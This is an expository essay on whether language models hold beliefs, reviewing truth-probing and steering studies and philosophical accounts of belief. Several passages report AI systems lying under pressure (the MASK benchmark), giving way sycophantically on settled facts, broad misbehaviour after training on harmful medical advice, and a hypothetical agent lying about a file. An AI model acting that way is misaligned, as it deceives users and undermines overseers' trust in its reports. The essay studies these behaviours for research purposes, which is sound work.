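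CCS was often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. It did worst, at about 62%, on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though its losses were tiny. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to satisfy both losses. At the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04.

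Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide which sentence of a pair contained the negation, but the adjustment didn't work on these sentences, though a better one might. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that too many properties other than truth also satisfy coherence. One example is "is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories". For anything the stories settle, exactly one of a statement and its negation has this property, so a probe that detected it would have very low losses and would classify "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as true.

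### Changing the activations

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for evidence of use as well as accuracy. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) they assembled cleaner sets of simple true and false statements, and found a direction by a method that needs hardly any training. It subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$\mathbf{t} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{false}}).$$

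They then asked a model whether a statement was true and altered its activations along such a direction while it was computing its answer. If the change makes the model more likely to call a true statement false, the model was probably using what the probe had found. The uncle would fail this test, because altering his niece's forecasts would not change his investments.

Negation still caused trouble. As Herrmann and Levinstein report, the direction for statements about cities differed from the direction for their negations, and one of Marks and Tegmark's explanations was that the model has no single truth feature. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that two directions are involved. Let **g** be a shift that true statements produce whether or not they contain "not", and let **q** be a shift that reverses when "not" is present. An ordinary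 true statement then moves the activations by **g** + **q**, and a true negated one moves them by **g** − **q**. A probe trained only on ordinary statements will point roughly along **g** + **q**. If **g** and **q** are at right angles, its reading for a true negated statement is

$$(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{q}) \cdot (\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{q}) = |\mathbf{g}|^2 - |\mathbf{q}|^2,$$

which is negative whenever **q** is the longer of the two. The probe will then call true negations false, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes tended to do.

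Poulis and colleagues probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, the two were about equal, and by the middle layers the general direction was dominant. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on ordinary sentences about cities but got nearly every comparison backwards on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

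Layer depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers and their probes still failed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and LLaMA 30B is an old model. So the early failures are good evidence against the early probes but poor evidence about what newer models represent.

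### A test of all four requirements

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements together in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained "controlled" linear probes on the residual streams of several language models and on single attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. Controls in this kind of work commonly check whether a probe could do as well with arbitrary labels. If it could, its success would be little evidence about the model.

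The large models did well on accuracy, since their activations clearly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also did well on use, since shifting the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did next. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard assessed it with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on. For uniformity, they found that training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were particularly encouraging for single heads. They conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

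This is the best evidence so far that one kind of state can partly meet all four requirements. The result on uniformity needs care, because the model may never use as a single direction what researchers find by training on many subjects at once. Similarly, nothing in a mouse's brain need use the fixed weights that Rule and colleagues fitted to recordings from every day. The result on use helps address this concern, but only to the extent that a change of belief would produce the same changes in behaviour. Making a model say "false" instead of "true" is a narrow change, and changing a direction that represented "the answer I'm supposed to give" would produce it too.

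### Other subjects and other wordings

Probes trained on one kind of truth often work on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested five kinds in Llama 3.3 70B, and probes trained on any one of them transferred well to the others. These probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the cases, including sycophantic lies, worked on all of them, so the model's activations did contain the information, but in a different direction from the one found by probes trained on a single kind.

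Probes trained on easy statements can also do worse on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A model can place every city in the right country and still get this wrong by miscounting. They scored probes by the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Truth could be read from the activations for both list lengths, but in different ways. Probes trained on sums with one operation also got worse on sums with two or three. This may not matter much for a person's standing beliefs, because checking a new sum is more like working something out than remembering that Paris is in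 France.

Changing the wording around a statement can change the truth direction, even for easy facts. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the truth direction in the early and middle layers was nearly at right angles to the one found without the question. Different ways of asking the question gave very similar directions, so the main difference was between judging a statement and merely reading it. They tested small models, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

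### What the speaker believes

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could be tracking instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Better data can rule some of these out. But researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most settled truths are commonly believed and asserted in textbooks.

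The last item on that list is a serious possibility for a system that learned from text by millions of people who disagree. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on single attention heads of Mistral 7B as it processed stories, and could decode both what a character believed and what was true in the story. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude from such work that models represent characters' beliefs separately from reality, and that these representations can affect the models' answers, though their connection to planning is brittle.

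A conversation can reverse a model's truth readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave the model Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and read its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They first told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer everything wrongly. Within a few exchanges, false answers got higher readings than true ones. The direction had apparently been tracking the expected answer, which had matched the true one only because developers train assistants to answer truthfully.

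So they trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that the direction had to match the facts in both. Then they replayed conversations in which an assistant gradually made strange claims. In one, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Readings for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about the subject of the conversation reversed. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science was still 95%.

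Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role and had not changed its mind. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether the copies were conscious, the readings switched with the side the model was taking. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings. This is what one would expect if the probe tracked what the current speaker accepts as true, since the assistant in the chakra conversation has no unusual opinions about sound, and someone telling a story isn't claiming that it is true.

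But that can't be the whole account, because a model can also speak for someone else without much change in its readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light, with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. When a prompt told the model whom to play, it adopted the identity every time. The falsehoods the character would have believed got somewhat higher readings than the others, but the difference was small.

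So the speaker's opinion influenced the reading somewhat but did not control it. The result may differ from the chakra conversation because models are trained on a great deal of text about Darwin and can play him as a familiar character while keeping the modern facts separate, whereas an assistant that drifts into odd claims has no familiar character to play. This is a guess, since the two experiments used different models and probes.

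### The passing reading and the lasting disposition

A probe's reading lasts no longer than the activations it comes from, so it can't be a standing belief. The disposition to produce the reading belongs to the weights and could last longer.

The difference is easy to write down. Let **h**(*x*, θ) be the activations that a model with weights θ produces for an input *x*, and let *T* be the set of activations that a good probe reads as true. A single reading is about one run of the model:

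$$\mathbf{h}(x, \theta) \in T.$$

The candidate for a standing belief that kangaroos are marsupials is a condition on the weights,

$$D = \{\, \theta : \mathbf{h}(x, \theta) \in T \ \text{ for most suitable inputs } x \,\},$$

where the suitable inputs state that kangaroos are marsupials in various words and settings. *D* is a partial state of the weights, and they can be in it whatever the model is reading at the time.

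Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief-like state has to be stable over time. They pointed out that a model's beliefs can change through training or within a conversation, and experiments on these two kinds of change test different things. Lampinen and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed the context, so the disposition could not have disappeared in the middle of the chakra conversation. Their experiment tested how wide the disposition is. The model was disposed to treat certain claims as false in most settings and as true after a particular sort of conversation.

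To find out whether a disposition lasts, researchers have to change the model's weights and measure it again. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. When truth probes trained on the original model were used on the assistant, they did between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better than probes trained on the assistant itself, across six sets of statements. The original model's truth direction also worked about as well as the assistant's own for switching the assistant's answers between "true" and "false", so the assistant still used the direction that had lasted.

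Such a result could be trivial if this training changed very little inside the model, but another direction, the "refusal direction", changed a lot. Adding the assistant's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all of a set of harmless requests, while adding the original model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

Du and colleagues also ran an experiment that came closer to testing a single fact. They gave the original model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and copied some of its activations into the assistant as it processed the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France". This almost always moved the assistant towards answering "true". Copying activations from the assistant into the original model often failed. The assistant could still use the original model's representations, but it had also acquired new ones that the original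 model could not use.

A truth direction can move without the model losing the disposition. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this kind of shift for probes that detect unsafe requests. After further training, the best direction for detecting them had rotated, but the old probes worked almost as well as before, with scores changing by about 0.01 or less in four models trained on another model's outputs. This is possible because two lines at an angle can still divide the same two groups of points. The evidence is about safety, not truth, but *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) also relies on what one model inherits from another. It ranks attention heads by truthfulness in one model and applies the ranking to an image-reading model built from it.

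Some training changes which statements a model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled their readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged each model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and counted how often it stood by a false claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the reading of false claims | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
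| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A fuller method for training character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% |

The first two rows are about what the historical characters believed. The last is about a model that began to misbehave widely after training on harmful medical advice, and it gives the rise for falsehoods about historical atrocities, the kind whose readings moved most. The model with the fuller character training shows why both measures are useful. It defended its falsehoods as much as the misaligned model did, but its readings had moved less than half as far. Readings also had a real but weak connection to behaviour for single statements. Among the historical claims, the model defended about 7% of those with low readings and 27% of those with high ones.

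Most of these experiments measure how well a model sorts a large collection of statements, and its accuracy can stay the same even if it loses one belief. A retrained model might keep its truth direction exactly but come to represent "kangaroos are marsupials" as false. It might also rotate the direction and leave every statement on the same side. The probes that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts come closer to testing a single belief, since they showed that the readings for particular claims switched between true and false after training. To test whether one belief endures, researchers would instead train the model on unrelated material and check with a fresh probe that it still represents the kangaroo sentence as true in many wordings. They would then alter the representation the probe reads to see whether the model's other answers about kangaroos still depend on it.

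## Whether belief requires a separate inner state

Suppose researchers ran that test and no probe found a stable representation of the claim that kangaroos are marsupials, even though the model answered that they are however the question was worded and drew the right conclusions from it. A representationalist would doubt that the model believes the claim. A dispositionalist or an interpretivist would have no reason to, since neither thinks a belief has to be a separate state behind the answers.

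### Belief on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that what someone believes depends only on fairly observable facts about them, not on how their brain or program is organised. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These tendencies hold only if nothing interferes, so a believer may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings, or even wear the dungarees to put off a suitor.

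Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she seeks company and talks to strangers, but being an extravert is just having those tendencies. A creature with the same tendencies and a very different brain would be equally extraverted.

He defends the view partly by imagining an alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and would never buy a pair except as a joke. Most of us would say that it believes they are hideous. He also imagines a creature built like us inside but with none of these reactions, and thinks we would deny that it has this belief. The second case is less convincing, because a creature that was really like us inside would presumably react as we do.

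He also argues from what the word "belief" is for. Suppose Trina and Jordan react to dungarees exactly alike, but we reserve "belief" for Trina because of how her brain works and say that Jordan only "schmelieves" they are hideous. We would then need a third word for what they have in common. We would use it most of the time, because we want to know what people will do, feel and infer, and we rarely know how their brains work.

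### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's own account of belief includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, so we can't use it to settle what an AI system believes unless we know whether the system is conscious. He therefore introduces belief\*, which requires only the right tendencies in behaviour and inner tendencies that one can define through behaviour.

A language model has the belief\* that kangaroos are marsupials if it consistently says so when asked and often relies on the claim when answering related questions. The model should also rarely deny the claim or say it doesn't know, and should usually draw the obvious conclusions from it. These tendencies must be fairly stable unless the model encounters contrary evidence. Belief\* is therefore an enduring state by definition, though the definition leaves open what makes it endure.

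In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models mostly failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He found the models' answers much more stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The same conditions apply to newer models.

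He expects robots to change how people talk. Suppose a nursing robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday and someone has secretly moved them. The robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has taken them. He predicts that it will be natural to say the robot thought the pills were there, and that people will soon say "belief" instead of "belief\*". This is plausible, but it doesn't show that "belief" already means belief\*.

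### The interpreter's view

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind are among the AI researchers who have adopted Dennett's interpretivism as a working definition of belief. They think an explicit inner representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

Those who deny that belief requires a separate inner state accept that the content of a belief can be partly open. Suppose a man arrives at work and says that he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is in the bedroom, in his coat pocket or on a flat surface somewhere. Several of these answers might predict his behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is right. A representationalist who thinks the man has a stored sentence has to say that it is one particular sentence, even if nobody can find out which.

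Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, compares beliefs with colours. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different people. When a photograph of a striped dress spread online in the 2010s, about 60% of people saw it as white and gold and about 30% as blue and black. Colour depends on how a surface reflects light, but Curry concludes that it also depends on the perceiver.

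Curry argues that the beliefs we attribute to one another similarly don't match inner states one-to-one. Two people can have the same belief with different brain states, and the same brain state could amount to different beliefs in different surroundings. Cognitive scientists may still discover inner states that they have good reason to call beliefs, but Curry holds that everyday talk about belief isn't about those states.

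If Curry is right, a user who says that a chatbot believes something and a researcher who finds no matching representation could both be correct. But Curry also holds that there would be no believers without creatures who attribute beliefs. This is harder to accept, since the woman would still tend to call kangaroos marsupials even if everyone who might interpret that tendency disappeared.

### Two systems that behave alike

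Representationalists reply that beliefs are supposed to explain behavior, and that these accounts leave out this role. We say that the woman calls kangaroos marsupials because she believes they are. If her belief is just her tendency to say and infer such things, this seems close to saying that she does it because she tends to. A representation in her memory would explain why she has all these tendencies together, and why she would lose most of them at once if she forgot.

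Schwitzgebel points out that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. But a chemist can explain what makes glass fragile, and two equally fragile objects might break for different reasons. Similarly, two systems could give identical answers even though only one has inner states that explain why its answers fit together.

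The usual example is a lookup table, which Smith and colleagues take from a 1981 paper by Ned Block. The table lists every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a next reply beside each one. The machine finds the conversation so far, prints the reply and does nothing else. If the replies are well chosen, it will talk about kangaroos just as someone with beliefs about them would.

Nobody could build it. Even if only 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be

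$$100^{50} = 10^{100}$$

conversations of 50 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But the example is meant to test what we mean by "belief", so it only has to be conceivable. Schwitzgebel accepts that on a purely behavioural account, even a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it reacted to everything as a believer does. The table would therefore have belief\*, and it is hard to see how someone who defines belief by successful prediction could exclude it.

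The apparent problem with the table becomes clearer if an engineer tries to change one of the machine's beliefs. She changes the reply to "Are kangaroos marsupials?" to "No". Every other entry stays the same, so the machine still outputs that baby kangaroos grow in a pouch because kangaroos are marsupials. To change everything that depends on the belief, she would have to rewrite each relevant entry. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about baking, its answers about ovens and maintenance budgets changed without a separate edit for each.

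If all the table's entries about kangaroos are correct, that is a partial state of the table, and it can last as long as the table does. But each reply depends on only one entry. The replies agree because whoever wrote them made them agree, perhaps by copying a language model's answers. The table is like Egan's robot, whose sensible behaviour came from Martians with a remote control.

A description of a system's behaviour can be useful even if nothing inside the system represents what it describes. Smith and colleagues consider a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may have nothing inside it that stands for them, because it finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves.

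The chess program produces all these moves with a single search procedure, which the table lacks. To credit the program with a tendency but deny the table a belief, we can require that a believer's answers have a common cause inside the believer. This requirement is stronger than interpretivism's, but weaker than requiring a stored sentence with the right content.

### Starting from behaviour

In practice, behaviour is still good evidence about what is inside a system, because any lookup table small enough to build would soon lack an entry for some question. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research on what models believe has to start with behaviour. They criticise the method of choosing an inner state, checking it against a list of features such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements, and calling it a belief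 if it fits.

Their main objection is that such a list doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on. A barrister can accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other arguments and may well be true, so it could pass the same tests as a belief. Unlike a belief, though, it depends on what is at stake. At home, if asked whether she would let the client look after her children, she may stop treating him as innocent.

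To tell the two apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what she does in each situation. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are too coarse for this. They add that a person may have beliefs that guide her in some situations but not others, which a probe used in only one kind of situation would miss too.

In a discussion of neuroscience, John Krakauer and colleagues argue that someone who studied an ostrich feather on its own would never discover flight. They also describe research on electric fish, which had long used signals that covered the whole animal. The researchers realised that prey produces narrower signals only after they watched fish hunt. When they tested narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

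For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation, and observing what the model does. In one experiment they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this is useful to know even if models have no beliefs.

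People who study internal states can fairly reply that behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. If a model gives one answer before a debate and another afterwards, its belief may have changed, or it may just be going along with the last speaker. Asking more questions may not help, since a model that lied consistently would give the same answers as a sincere one. A researcher can instead read the model's activations before and after the debate, or change them and see whether its choices change. She can also vary the stakes, as Friedman and Duede want. Their argument therefore counts strongly against using probes without a wide range of behavioural tests, but it gives no reason to prefer behaviour alone.

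### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested directly whether beliefs help predict what models do, using 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

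For each case, they asked for 16 separate outputs. Three were judgements of probability, one of them a number and the others a choice from a scale. The remaining 13 were decisions, such as whether to vote a player out or take a bet. If the model had a belief about the case, a single degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all 16. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision was

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1 - z},$$

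where α and β are fitted to each kind of decision and β has to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 0.7 and β is 1, a model with *z* = 0.2 says yes 33% of the time and one with *z* = 0.5 says yes 67% of the time. If α is 3.5 and β is 5, these figures become 3% and 97%. The model is equally likely to say yes or no at about *z* = 0.33 in both cases, but in the second it follows its belief much more strictly.

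Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases, then estimated *z* for new ones from the probability judgements alone and used it to predict the decisions, and vice versa. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

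They also put the same decision in different ways. A bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when

$$2p - (1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, a model should act whenever the probability of illness is above one third. It should therefore make the same decisions whether it is told how bad each error is or given the threshold directly. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model.

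This is good evidence that capable models meet an interpretivist's standard on such problems. Capability depends on more than size, however. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* found that further training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent, while making the models larger did not by itself do so.

The result provides less evidence about inner states, because a table of copied answers would be just as predictable. It also provides little evidence about lasting beliefs, because the model was given the patient's details each time and could have formed a new judgement for every question while still giving 16 consistent answers.

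### Whether commitments survive pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested five claims that models should already be sure of, including that the Earth isn't flat, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain. They define a core belief as one that many others depend on, so a believer should protect it even when she can't answer an argument against it.

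The study tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In each conversation, a user asserted the opposite of a true claim and then applied up to 20 kinds of pressure without offering any evidence about the claim. In some messages, the user said that the model knew nothing and only repeated its training data. In others, the user appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it or attacked the way it argued. Each model had five fresh conversations about each claim, and it counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of them.

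Every model backed down under some kind of pressure. The older ones often did when the user appealed to friendship. Some of the newer ones resisted that but yielded to philosophical arguments that they couldn't verify their own reasoning. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these claims as open to debate, defending them until they had no answer and then withdrawing them.

In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, the best models did better. In its supplement, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 held out on all five claims through 65 turns, or 13 per claim, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. The later version used longer conversations, which may explain why GPT-5.2 eventually yielded. Giving GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality was also enough to make it put the probability that the Apollo landings happened at 50% after long pressure. Some changes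 of answer didn't last. Gemini 3 Pro declared that evolution was false, then took it back when the user pressed it to say so again.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do, because one failure in five conversations counted the same as five. It also didn't include less important claims for comparison, so the models may still have protected the core ones more. It had no human participants. A philosophy student may agree in a seminar that she can't prove the Earth is round, then book a round-the-world flight that afternoon. We would judge what she believes mostly by the booking. To judge a model the same way, a researcher would have to check whether it still added up a bill correctly after agreeing that 2 + 2 = 5.

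The two studies can't really be compared, though they may seem to conflict. At most one model, DeepSeek V3.2, appears in both. Smolin and Wilder asked about uncertain cases and put no pressure on the models, while Sokol and colleagues put heavy pressure on them about facts that nobody doubts. A model could be coherent in the first setting and still give way in the second. A more informative study would combine the methods by measuring the 16 outputs before and after an attempt to talk a model out of its view. If only its stated opinion changed, the model was probably humouring the user. If its bets and other decisions changed too, it would be harder to deny that its belief had changed.

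### How much inconsistency belief can bear

Critics can still say that a system whose answers change this easily doesn't believe anything. Smith and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs to models, but they agree that these beliefs are much less stable across contexts than those of people or animals.

People are not very consistent either. *On Multiplying Classes of Belief-like States* (Thompson 2016) discusses a hiker on a sturdy transparent platform over the Grand Canyon, who trembles while sincerely denying that he is afraid. One could call him irrational, or say that something more primitive than belief makes him tremble. Another option is Lewis and Stalnaker's idea that a person may use different maps on different occasions. Thompson also traces this idea to Andy Egan (not the Egan who defended minimalism), and describes a mind divided into fragments, each a fairly consistent set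 of beliefs.

Lewis gave an example from his own life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. He got by because he never used all three beliefs at once.

The earlier definition of a belief as a condition on a person's map can allow for this. Let *M*~c~(*s*) be the possibilities that someone in total state *s* leaves open when she is dealing with situation *c*. Her believing *p* in that situation is then the partial state

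$$\{\, s \in S : M_c(s) \subseteq p \,\}.$$

She can be in one such state for conversations about the street and in another for conversations about the railway, and both can last for years. So a person who gives different answers in different situations may still have enduring beliefs, each of which guides her in only some situations.

A defender of language models could explain their answers about the flat Earth the same way. A model might have one fragment that guides geography lessons and another that takes over when a user demands trust. Sokol and colleagues report that models yielded in similar ways across different runs. That pattern fits this explanation better than it fits random wavering.

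But the explanation becomes too easy if we can add a new fragment for every change of answer. In the extreme case, each possible conversation would have its own fragment, and the fragments would amount to the lookup table. Fragments explain something only if there are few of them and each guides many different tasks. When Lewis was using the fragment that contained the railway, it would have affected the directions he gave, the maps he drew and where he expected the sun to set.

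Belief is therefore compatible with a good deal of inconsistency between situations, as long as the differences follow a pattern, but with much less inconsistency within a single situation. If a model answers the same question with "waffles" half the time and "eggs" the other half, with nothing else changed, it has no belief about which is better. Changes should also depend on the evidence and on how sure the believer was. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that, on average, a model shouldn't defer to a user more often when it is confident than when it isn't. Either a generally stubborn model or a generally compliant one could meet this standard.

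### Telling a lie from a mistake

These questions matter in practice when researchers test whether a model lies. Someone who says the museum is open on Mondays when it is closed has lied only if she believed it was closed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore try to measure a model's belief separately from its statement. They count a model as lying if it says something that differs from what it believes and intends somebody to accept the statement as true.

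MASK has 1,500 examples. In each, one prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. Researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they use two additional, indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent. If the answers are inconsistent, the test counts the model as having no belief about that fact. A second language model identifies what each answer claims. The final verdicts matched the researchers' own in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

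The models, all from early 2025 or earlier, lied in 27% to 63% of examples in the main comparison. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more. These results depend on how the test treats inconsistency. Only lies lower a model's honesty score, so a model that answered the neutral questions at random would rarely lie and could score well. The researchers also built the intention to mislead into the examples but didn't check whether each model had it.

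Another difficulty is that the neutral question and the pressured one are different prompts, and the model's belief may change between them. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen, and usually kept doing so when questioned. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its false answer was sincere.

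In other cases the model may be telling a story, and an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying. One MASK example casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that examples of this kind have no separate questions about belief, because the prompt supplies the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the secret service prompt by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

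An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and that in an ordinary conversation its only actions are more statements. They see more promise in agents, whose other actions can contradict what they say. For example, an agent that tells its user a file is missing and then opens it gives better evidence of a lie than any series of questions could.

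Developers would also like a detector that reads a model's activations and warns when the model is deceiving someone. To test one, they need examples they already know are deceptive, which requires knowing what the model believed at the time. Even with perfect examples, a detector trained on some lies will recognise new ones only if the old and new lies have something in common inside the model. In a lookup table, they would have nothing in common internally. A developer can therefore accept Dennett's account of what a belief is, but her detector will work only if deception in real models happens to have a shared inner cause.

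## What a lasting state needs besides persistence

Many enduring partial states are not beliefs. A wide ring in an oak's trunk carries the information that the tree grew well one year, and the ring stays as it is while the oak loses branches and adds new wood. But nothing the oak does depends on that information.

Unlike the oak, a printed encyclopedia contains sentences that are true or false. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" can stay on the page for a century. Shanahan, whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, points out that saying Wikipedia "knew" this is a figure of speech. Only a reader can draw a conclusion from the sentence, and changing it in print would not change the entry on Rwanda.

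A thermostat's 20°C setting is a lasting state that affects what the thermostat does. But it controls only one switch and can't combine with other information. It is also more like a goal than a belief, because the thermostat heats the room to match the setting rather than adjusting the setting to match the room.

Philosophers have proposed that a lasting state is a belief only if it represents something, the believer holds what it represents to be true rather than just entertaining it, she can reason with it and act on it, and it has some connection with consciousness. Language models meet some of these conditions better than others.

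### Information that never becomes a belief

People also have lasting inner states that carry information but aren't beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls them subdoxastic states, and one of his examples is grammar. A native speaker can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but often can't say which rule it breaks. Something in her must store information about grammar, probably for most of her life, yet we wouldn't say she believes the rules.

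Other subdoxastic states last only a moment. In experiments by Béla Julesz, viewers looked at two identical patterns of random dots, one with each eye, and saw no depth. When he moved a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to be in front of or behind the rest. The viewers' visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers could report only that some dots looked nearer.

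Stich finds two differences between these states and beliefs. When asked about their beliefs, people can normally become aware of them and report them, but they can't do this with the shift between two retinal images. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning almost any belief can lead to almost any other if the person has suitable further beliefs. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a grammatical rule *r*, and she believes that if *r* is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but a linguist who believed both *r* and that conditional probably would.

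Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. Since he thought that only beliefs take part in inference, he concluded that even retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He thinks the dispute is about more than words. If states that people can report and reason with freely work differently from the rest, psychologists will need a name for them, and "belief" is already in use.

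A state can show one of Stich's two differences without the other. A later paper with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is ready to judge consciously that a principle of syntax is true but who never draws the conclusion about Chomsky. It uses such cases to argue for separating beliefs from subdoxastic states by consciousness instead of inference. It seems natural to say that this person believes the principle but has failed to see what follows from it.

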